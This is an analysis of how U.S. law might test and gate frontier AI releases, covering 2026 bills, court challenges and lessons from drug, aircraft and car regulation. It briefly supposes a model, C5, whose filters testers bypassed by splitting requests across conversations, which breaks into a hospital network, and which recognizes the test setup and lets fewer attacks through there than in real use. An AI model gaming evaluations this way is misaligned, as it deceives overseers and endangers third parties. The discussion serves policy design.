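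The institute disclosed the incident itself, but not every agency would. A federal law should require testers as well as developers to report such incidents, and should specify who warns the victims and who pays for the damage. If the agency runs C5 without safeguards and C5 breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital should not have to work out whether to complain to Corvane or to the government.

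## Deciding on release after the tests

In the original example, federal testers got past C5's filters in 4.6% of their attempts, and this failure kept C5 off the market until it passed a second test. Congress could choose a weaker consequence, and most current proposals contain one.

### From advice to approval

The options run from weakest to strongest:

| Consequence | After C5 fails | If the agency misses its deadline |
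|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agency tells Corvane about the splitting trick, and Corvane decides what to do | Corvane can launch without the advice |
| Publication | The agency also publishes the 4.6%, but Corvane can still launch | Corvane can launch, and customers see no federal result |
| Limited release | Corvane can sell C5 only to customers it has vetted | Corvane can sell to everyone, unless the law keeps the limit in place |
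| Required correction | Corvane can sell C5 but must fix the filters by a set date | Corvane still has to make the repair, but nobody has checked it |
| Temporary hold | Corvane can't sell C5 for a fixed period, such as 45 days | The hold expires and Corvane can launch |
| No sale without approval | Corvane can't sell C5 until it passes | C5 stays off the market |

Advice is enough when the developer wants to fix a flaw and can do so quickly and cheaply, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent in one business day. It is less likely to work on Corvane, whose repair takes a month and costs $200 million in delayed sales. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues introduced in 2024, relied on voluntary standards and testing of this kind.

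Publication lets customers, insurers and investors react to a bad result. A bank might refuse to buy C5, for example. But most victims of an attack would not be Corvane's customers, and a hospital can't protect itself from C5 by refusing to buy it.

A limited release reduces the number of potential attackers. Suppose one C5 customer in 10,000 wants to use it for a serious attack. Two million customers would include about 200 attackers, while 5,000 companies would include an average of 0.5, even without vetting. If 1 in 1,000 successful requests for help ends in a catastrophe, as in the earlier calculation, a limited release of C5 with its failing filters would cause about 0.00002 catastrophes a year. A general release with filters that just pass would cause 0.004, roughly 170 times as many.

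A limited release gives the chosen customers a head start on their competitors, so whoever picks them has a valuable favor to give. It is also useless for an open-weight model, because any of those customers could pass on the weights.

A required correction suits a product that is already on sale. Update 5 loosened C5's filters and raised their failure rate to 3%. A ban at that point would have cut off every customer, while an order to restore the old filters by the next day would have removed the danger with little disruption.

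Under a hold, C5 goes on sale unless the agency stops it, whereas under an approval rule it stays off the market until the agency agrees. The difference matters most when the agency is late, because a late decision delays the sale only under an approval rule.

Suppose the agency is a month late with C5. If Corvane has to wait, it loses $200 million. If it can launch, the cost depends on whether C5 has a serious flaw. Suppose such a flaw brings a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster that month, which is an expected loss of $500 million. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than 40% of models reach the agency with a serious flaw. (The true break-even point is probably lower, because some customers would buy from a rival in the meantime and the country would lose less than Corvane does.)

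A law could also avoid an all-or-nothing default by, for example, giving the agency one 30-day extension if it publishes a reason, and then allowing a limited release until the test is finished. The testing period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by sending its safety case late. The agency should have to list any missing items within a few days so that it can't pause the testing period whenever it falls behind.

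American merger law has a similar waiting period. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days after notifying the government. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the merger they normally have to persuade a judge. Applying this rule to C5 would protect Corvane more than an approval rule would, because the agency would have to defend its 4.6% figure in court before it could stop the launch for long.

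### Current practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the administration used both a hold and a limited release in June 2026, although no AI statute provides for either. The hold was a June 12 export control directive against Anthropic that forced the company to remove its Mythos and Fable models from public access.

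Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those in the United States. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why an export rule cut off Americans too.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

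The delay for GPT-5.6 was 12 days, compared with C5's three months. But neither side published what the government examined in that time or what result would have extended the limit, so a competitor preparing its own launch couldn't learn from the episode what it would have to do.

#### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. After the government took Anthropic's models off the market, other developers had reason to treat its requests as orders.

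In his article, Adam Conner worries most about favoritism. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model while clearing a rival in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't show that either has happened. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

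The administration describes the system as voluntary. Defense One (2026) reported that the June 2 executive order forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance, but the order's wording is somewhat weaker. It states that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, which leaves intact any powers that agencies have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's existing power over exports.

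Both accounts can therefore be partly right. The order did not create a licensing requirement, but OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked, and waited until they agreed. One request to one company is weak evidence of a permanent system. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases, which suggests that this was not the only case.

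An informal request is quick and flexible, which helps when officials learn of a danger days before a launch. But it leaves no written order for the developer to appeal or for the public to read. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the president.

### The proposals in Congress

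None of the main proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 and was still pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan published her revised version in November. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and are still taking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

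| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Who can stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI | None that a model must pass | Only the developer | Overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | IVOs, for the largest developers | The developer's own thresholds, within federal minimum requirements for frameworks | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
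| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | The federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approval before release | The federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Government evaluators | Federal safety requirements | The federal government, for a serious and immediate danger | Sets a minimum that states can exceed |

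#### OpenAI's blueprint

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. After month 9, Corvane could write that it had read about the 4.6% figure, considered the risk acceptable and launched C5.

The blueprint would put some commercial pressure on developers. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on one for sensitive work. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could launch without penalty but might have to do without government customers until someone evaluated the model. The rule requires only that a system be evaluated, so C5 could fail the evaluation and still qualify.

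OpenAI reasonably argues that developers should make the decision at first, because a new institution needs skill and credibility before it takes on more responsibility. If CAISI blocked a safe model because of a faulty test, it might lose political support for all its work. But the blueprint doesn't give CAISI the power to block releases at any later stage. Leaving the decision to developers is also convenient for OpenAI, which would keep control over its own launches.

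#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text does not require a federal test before each release. An IVO reports at least every six months, so Corvane could launch C5 just after one report and sell it for almost half a year before the next. The U.S. House text would reduce this gap by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time and by requiring an IVO to report within seven days of deciding that its earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

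Suppose an IVO finds C5's splitting problem in a regular assessment. Corvane has 14 days to describe its planned repairs. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether they are adequate, and Corvane must report to the Under Secretary by day 30. C5 can stay on sale throughout. The Under Secretary would later write federal rules on when a correction becomes compulsory.

The Commerce Secretary could go further and suspend C5's development, sale or internal use, but only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this ambiguously, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster, on a literal reading C5 poses a present risk on the day it goes on sale, even if the disaster may be decades away. In ordinary English, however, "imminent" means that the disaster is near.

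Whether the power would apply to C5 depends on which reading is used. With 200 attackers, filters that fail 4.6% of the time and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a success ends in catastrophe, C5 would cause one catastrophe every 109 years on average. A Secretary could call that a present risk, but a judge might not call it imminent. Congress could avoid the dispute by setting a numerical threshold, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in the next year.

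The suspension could apply only to certain customers or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. For C5, the order might ban sales until the filters connect requests across conversations. This would be better than a complete ban, and Corvane would know what to repair.

The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. A state could then set the 2% limit that the federal law lacks.

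#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Of the five proposals in the table, only the MONITOR Act would normally require government approval for advanced models. Corvane could not sell C5 in month 9 even if nobody considered a disaster imminent. IVOs would do the testing, so a lenient one could help a dangerous model reach the market with the government's approval. Their mistakes would therefore matter more than under the FRONTIER Act.

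In September, before introducing the bill, Schiff called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that idea, because government evaluators would work inside the companies. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The final text will need to specify what happens to a model like C5, which fails a test but may not pose an immediate danger.

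The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If C5 broke into a hospital's network without its user asking it to, the hospital could seek compensation from Corvane. This gives the developer a reason to be careful even after a model passes its tests, although a company cannot lose more than its assets are worth.

#### Anthropic's draft

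Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

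As Politico described it, the list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. It could also exclude a model that makes many small attacks easier. If C5 helped criminals do $20 million of damage to each of 200 companies, the damage would total $4 billion, but whether it counted would depend on whether the law treated the attacks as one risk or 200.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This is plausible because a law that lists the only grounds for blocking a model can rule out powers the government already uses, including export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were also angry and that Anthropic said it would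 revise the bill. A company spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible policies that Anthropic had promoted openly since June.

A strict limit on blocking releases would make the power harder to abuse. If the June directive against Anthropic had required written evidence of a disaster on this scale, officials would have had trouble using it to punish a company they disliked. But a limit that strict would also let C5 launch after failing its test. Congress could instead give the agency a modest power for ordinary failures, such as a 30-day hold on sales, and reserve longer bans for the gravest dangers.

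#### When the duties begin

If the July FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, the first rules would be due by August 28. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors by March 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualified as large, whichever came later. If the SAFE AI Act became law on the same day, most of it would not take effect until September 2028. At four releases a year, Corvane would launch four models before the FRONTIER Act's main duties applied and six before the SAFE AI Act's did.

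OpenAI's blueprint sets no start date for mandatory evaluations. They would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which makes sense for a center with a $15 million budget but could delay them indefinitely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the obligations the blueprint lists form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The blueprint's evaluations, audits and procurement rule all depend on methods that do not exist yet.

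Congress could set a fixed start date and limit the first tests to those the agency can already run. For example, testers could check C5's filters against cyberattack in the first year and add tests for loss of control when they have good ones. An emergency power needs no such preparation and could take effect the day the president signs the law.

#### State law

The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national law that protects Americans and supports innovation. A developer sells the same model in every state, so 50 different tests would multiply its costs without necessarily finding more flaws.

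Bullock argued in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that the June draft would do more harm than good because of the override. If Congress removes a state duty and the federal replacement is weak or late, the public is worse off than with no federal law.

The July text narrowed the override. According to King, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the bill's speed but objected that it would displace state laws on frontier models without protecting whistleblowers.

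It isn't clear whether the July text would override the three existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but adds that the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. A developer would argue that the ban covers all three laws, and a state would argue that its law isn't new. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming the sections it wants to override.

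It could also delay the override until the federal agency has tested its first models. States would then keep their protections while the federal government hires staff and writes rules, and companies that want one national standard would have a reason to help the agency get started.

### How a hold would fare in court

#### Statutory authority

A federal agency can stop a product only if a statute gives it that power. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Barring foreign users from Fable 5 fits the purpose of that law much better than barring Americans from it.

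In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under both rulings, the government would probably struggle to defend a claim that export law lets it approve every frontier model. It could more easily defend a temporary control on one model with a known weakness.

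Developers would still find export controls hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the usual court review for arbitrary agency action, so a company would mostly have to argue that the agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. This makes export law attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly.

The July FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the Commerce Department from avoiding the bill's procedures by calling such a restriction an export control. But it could still cite another reason, such as a foreign government's access to the model, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

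#### Notice and appeal

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. Courts consider how much the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much additional procedures would help, and weigh these against the public interest. In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

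The July text follows this pattern:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order can last up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal trial court in Washington and on to the appeals court there.

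Each order must also state the conditions that would end it. Congress receives a copy, and a developer that ignores an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The two orders together could stop C5 for 135 days, well over the two months Corvane took to repair the filters and pass a second test.

This is far more protection than Anthropic had in June. Its weakest part is timing, because a 45-day order may expire before a judge reaches a final decision, and by then Corvane would have lost about $300 million. A judge could suspend the order sooner if Corvane showed it was likely to win, but few judges would overrule the government on a possible catastrophe after a few days of argument. The quick hearing inside the department is therefore the more useful protection, even though the official who holds it may work for the Secretary who issued the order.

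The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish test methods. The department must apply such methods and attach the technical assessment to its finding only if the Secretary has published some that bear on the danger. Congress should require an assessment in every case, allowing a short delay in emergencies.

#### Is releasing a model protected speech?

A developer could also argue that a model is a form of expression and that a hold is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security.

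The best precedents for developers come from the 1990s, when the government required export licenses for encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that requiring a license for one mathematician's source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

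The case for treating a model's weights as speech is weaker, because weights are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what software does even when the code expresses something. If C5 breaks into a computer, the law can treat this as conduct, as it does when a person breaks in. Courts usually uphold a rule aimed at conduct if it serves an important public interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

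It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects the words a model writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree. A rule that C5 must not carry out break-ins is legally safer than a rule that it must not explain a dangerous biological method, because the second depends on the content of the answer. However, the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, so a narrow rule against help with mass-casualty weapons might survive.

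If judges treated a model like a film or a book, the July text would have a serious problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system, partly because it left the exhibitor to go to court. The Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. Under the July text, the Secretary must justify an order at the hearing, but the developer has to request the hearing and file the lawsuit. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the Secretary to seek a judge's approval within, say, 14 days of any order. This change would be worthwhile even if the speech argument failed, because it would also fix the timing problem for Corvane.

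In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials can't use threats against a private party to suppress speech they dislike. To challenge the informal June request on that basis, OpenAI would have had to show that the request was really a threat and that releasing GPT-5.6 was speech. It had little reason to sue over a 12-day delay.

Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Officials would almost certainly violate the Constitution if they held back C5 because its answers were too critical of the president, but a company that wanted a quick launch might change the model rather than sue. A law could guard against this by listing the dangers that testers may consider and requiring officials to publish every condition they attach to a release.

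The speech argument is strongest for open-weight models, because putting a file online for anyone to study and change is closer to publishing than selling an online service is. An order issued after release also does the least good for these models, because nobody can recall the file. A court would therefore have to stop the release temporarily to decide properly whether stopping it was legal.

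## What drug, aircraft and car regulation shows

American regulators have judged drugs, aircraft and cars for decades, mostly on evidence from the makers' own testing. None of these systems exactly matches the two-phase approach. The government's role ranges from approving every product to checking a few that are already on sale.

| System | Who tests | Limit | Time before sale | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
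| New drugs | The maker, under a plan the government has seen | Benefits must outweigh risks for a stated use | Several years of trials, then a review of 8 to 12 months | The maker pays for trials; company fees cover most of the review |
| Aircraft designs | The maker, with some employees acting for the government | About one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | The maker pays for tests and those employees; taxes and airline charges pay for federal staff |
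| Car emissions | The maker; the government retests a few dozen vehicles a year | Grams of each pollutant per mile | A new certificate for every model year | The maker, including a fee for each certificate |
| Car safety | The maker; the government tests some cars after sale | Federal safety standards | No wait for approval | The maker pays for its tests and any recall; taxes pay for federal tests |

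### Drugs

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. Trials then normally have three phases:

- **Phase I:** 20 to 100 people, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects and find a safe dose.
- **Phase II:** Up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence on whether it works.
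- **Phase III:** Typically 300 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years. Researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the company and FDA staff agree before a trial on its end points, the measurements that will decide whether the drug has worked. The company can't pick whichever measurement looks best afterward. FDA statisticians reanalyze the data, and inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials.

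FDA staff don't treat patients themselves, so the system is closer to the Romney bill, under which developers would have run the government's evaluation, than to the federal test of C5. But the FDA sees the plan before the trial and the detailed data afterwards. Under similar rules, the agency would have read Corvane's plan for its 300 red-team attempts and could have asked for some that split a request across conversations.

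#### Deadlines

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months, and on 90% of applications for drugs that promise a significant improvement within six months. For a new active ingredient, the clock starts after a 60-day check of the application, so the company waits 12 months in the first case and 8 in the second. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market.

In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the waiting period started again. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe.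 In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold, along with proof that the drug works.

Kelsey's case shows that a waiting period can stop a dangerous product, but only if a reviewer keeps objecting while the company presses for a decision. Under an approval rule, the reviewer can simply wait for the missing evidence.

#### Fees

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, puts the base revenue from these fees at about $1.5 billion in *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Applications must supply 20% of the money and the annual charges 80%, according to a Federal Register notice.

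A formula sets the total the agency collects, so another approval spreads the cost over more products without increasing the agency's revenue. An annual levy on AI developers would have the same advantage.

An AI agency should not copy the way the FDA and companies agree on fees, because a permanent levy with no negotiation would be safer. Congress has to renew the FDA's fee program every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must also regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage over their regulator.

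#### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999 after trials with about 5,000 patients. In a later trial, 46 of the 1,287 people given Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 of the 1,299 given a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that by then it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

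The original trials of Vioxx were too small and too short to show clearly that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people, so researchers need many patients to detect a small increase. But in a trial that Merck completed in 2000, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on another painkiller. Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart, and the FDA took until 2002 to get a stronger warning onto the label.

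Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. Early results were disappointing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). A company has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, so a developer's promise to finish a test after launch is worth less than the same test before launch.

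### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets the maker's employees do much of the checking. Boeing has a unit for this under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), with more than 1,000 employees according to Air Freight News. Boeing pays their salaries, but they decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet federal rules. The arrangement saves the FAA from hiring hundreds more engineers and uses people who know the aircraft well.

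#### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines affected the aircraft's stability, so Boeing added flight control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the airflow. A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

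Democratic staff of a House committee investigated for 18 months. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes several occasions when Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not tell it what they knew:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
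- In 2013, one agreed with a plan not to emphasize MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. These were the main causes of the crashes two years later, but the FAA did not hear of the concerns.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee acknowledged that staying silent had in some cases broken no FAA rule.

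The Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a nonpartisan 2021 review. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

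Boeing also changed the software after the FAA first looked at it. MCAS could originally move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and engineers later raised this to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA on the change, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). An AI developer could cause the same problem by giving a model new tools after the agency has read its safety case.

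Besides delegation, the FAA's own decisions contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which shows that a company can misjudge a danger even when it has a lot to lose.

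The government had also been warned about this same system of delegation. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), a report by the Department of Transportation OIG, came out 17 months before the FAA certified the MAX.

#### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including any system that can move the aircraft's controls without pilot input. The FAA must review critical or unusual design features before it delegates work on them, and it must approve each manufacturer's employee who will act on its behalf. The act forbids manufacturers from interfering with those employees. It also set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted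 them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The FAA did more of the work itself for a while. HSToday reports that the agency's own staff judged whether the design changes to the repaired MAX met the rules. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022.

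In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which Boeing and federal inspectors issued these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said in July that production quality findings had been comparable over eight months, and it returned the task of issuing them to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

An AI agency could compare private and federal testers in a similar way, for example by randomly choosing who retests each updated model. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew that the agency was watching. The trial also concerned finished aircraft rather than design approval, where the MAX's problems arose.

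The MAX case is a reason not to let Corvane's staff certify C5 on the government's behalf. If Congress allows this, anyone who finds a serious problem should have to report it to the agency and the company at the same time. Under such a rule, the concerns raised in 2016 would have reached the FAA before it certified the aircraft.

### Cars

#### Emissions and Volkswagen

Carmakers test their own vehicles for pollution and apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate for each model year. They must also test some cars that customers have already driven. The EPA retests a few dozen vehicles a year at its laboratory in Michigan, choosing them partly at random and partly from complaints and earlier results.

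Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 passed these tests because their software detected the tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In a standard laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stays almost still, and the software checked for such signs. On the road, it turned the controls down, which probably improved performance and fuel economy.

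The diesel Jetta's limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, according to the EPA. Regulators alleged emissions of up to 40 times that limit, which would be 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice what the rules allowed diesel cars in the 1990s.

The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* describes how outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily in normal use, so it paid West Virginia University researchers to measure emissions on American roads. Using portable equipment in three cars, they found that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit on the road, although both had passed in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, met its targets in most driving, which showed that the standard was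 achievable.

Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels. In June 2016 it agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion covering about 499,000 cars, or roughly $29,000 a car. The EPA counts about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, including those with larger engines.

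Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped, because every one would have passed. The university's test worked because it used a different method. Suppose C5 recognized the agency's test setup and let through only 1% of attacks there, but let through 10% from ordinary customers. Another 10,000 attempts in the same setup would only confirm the 1% rate. In 100 attempts through ordinary accounts, testers would get past the filters about 10 times on average, and the chance of two or fewer successes would be about 1 in 500.

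Outsiders need access to run such a test. Anyone can buy a Jetta and drive it, but an AI company can close the account of a researcher who attacks its model. Congress could protect researchers who test a released model in good faith and report what they find.

#### Safety certification

Since the 1960s, Congress has let carmakers, rather than the government, certify that each model meets federal safety standards, such as limits on the forces a crash-test dummy can experience. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them. It also investigates defects and can order a recall, which requires the maker to repair the cars for free.

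A carmaker can therefore start selling a new model, or update it, without waiting for the agency. But the public discovers some defects while driving the cars. General Motors sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about the switch for about a decade before the company began a recall in 2014. The recall grew to 2.6 million cars, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Federal officials had considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

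Self-certification is easiest to defend when each failure harms only a few people and someone can see enough failures to act on them. It suits most updates to C5 better than it suits the first release of a model that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether an FDA-style system could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. They argue that its success with drugs depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet, though policy could create some of them. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, examines which of the FDA's methods would be useful but takes no position on whether the country needs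 a new AI agency.

#### A stable product

A drug on sale contains the same molecule as the drug in the trials, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell expect this to be harder with AI models because developers and customers keep changing them. The comparison with drugs holds for a single version of C5, but not for the product customers use over a year, because Corvane updated it five times in that period.

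Aircraft are a better comparison here than drugs. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on the original 737, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models. The FAA has still not finished carrying out the recommendation to update its rule on changed aircraft. An AI law would have the same weakness if it required thorough testing of first releases but allowed careless testing of updates.

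The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks the FDA's methods best fit finished applications, such as a program that reads medical scans, because testers can check whether the program does that one job safely. For the general-purpose models behind them, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system, and requiring at least clear documentation. Testing by application is sensible for most harms, but like other rules based on intended use, it can miss dangers from other uses, so someone still has to test the model itself for a few grave dangers.

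#### Agreed end points

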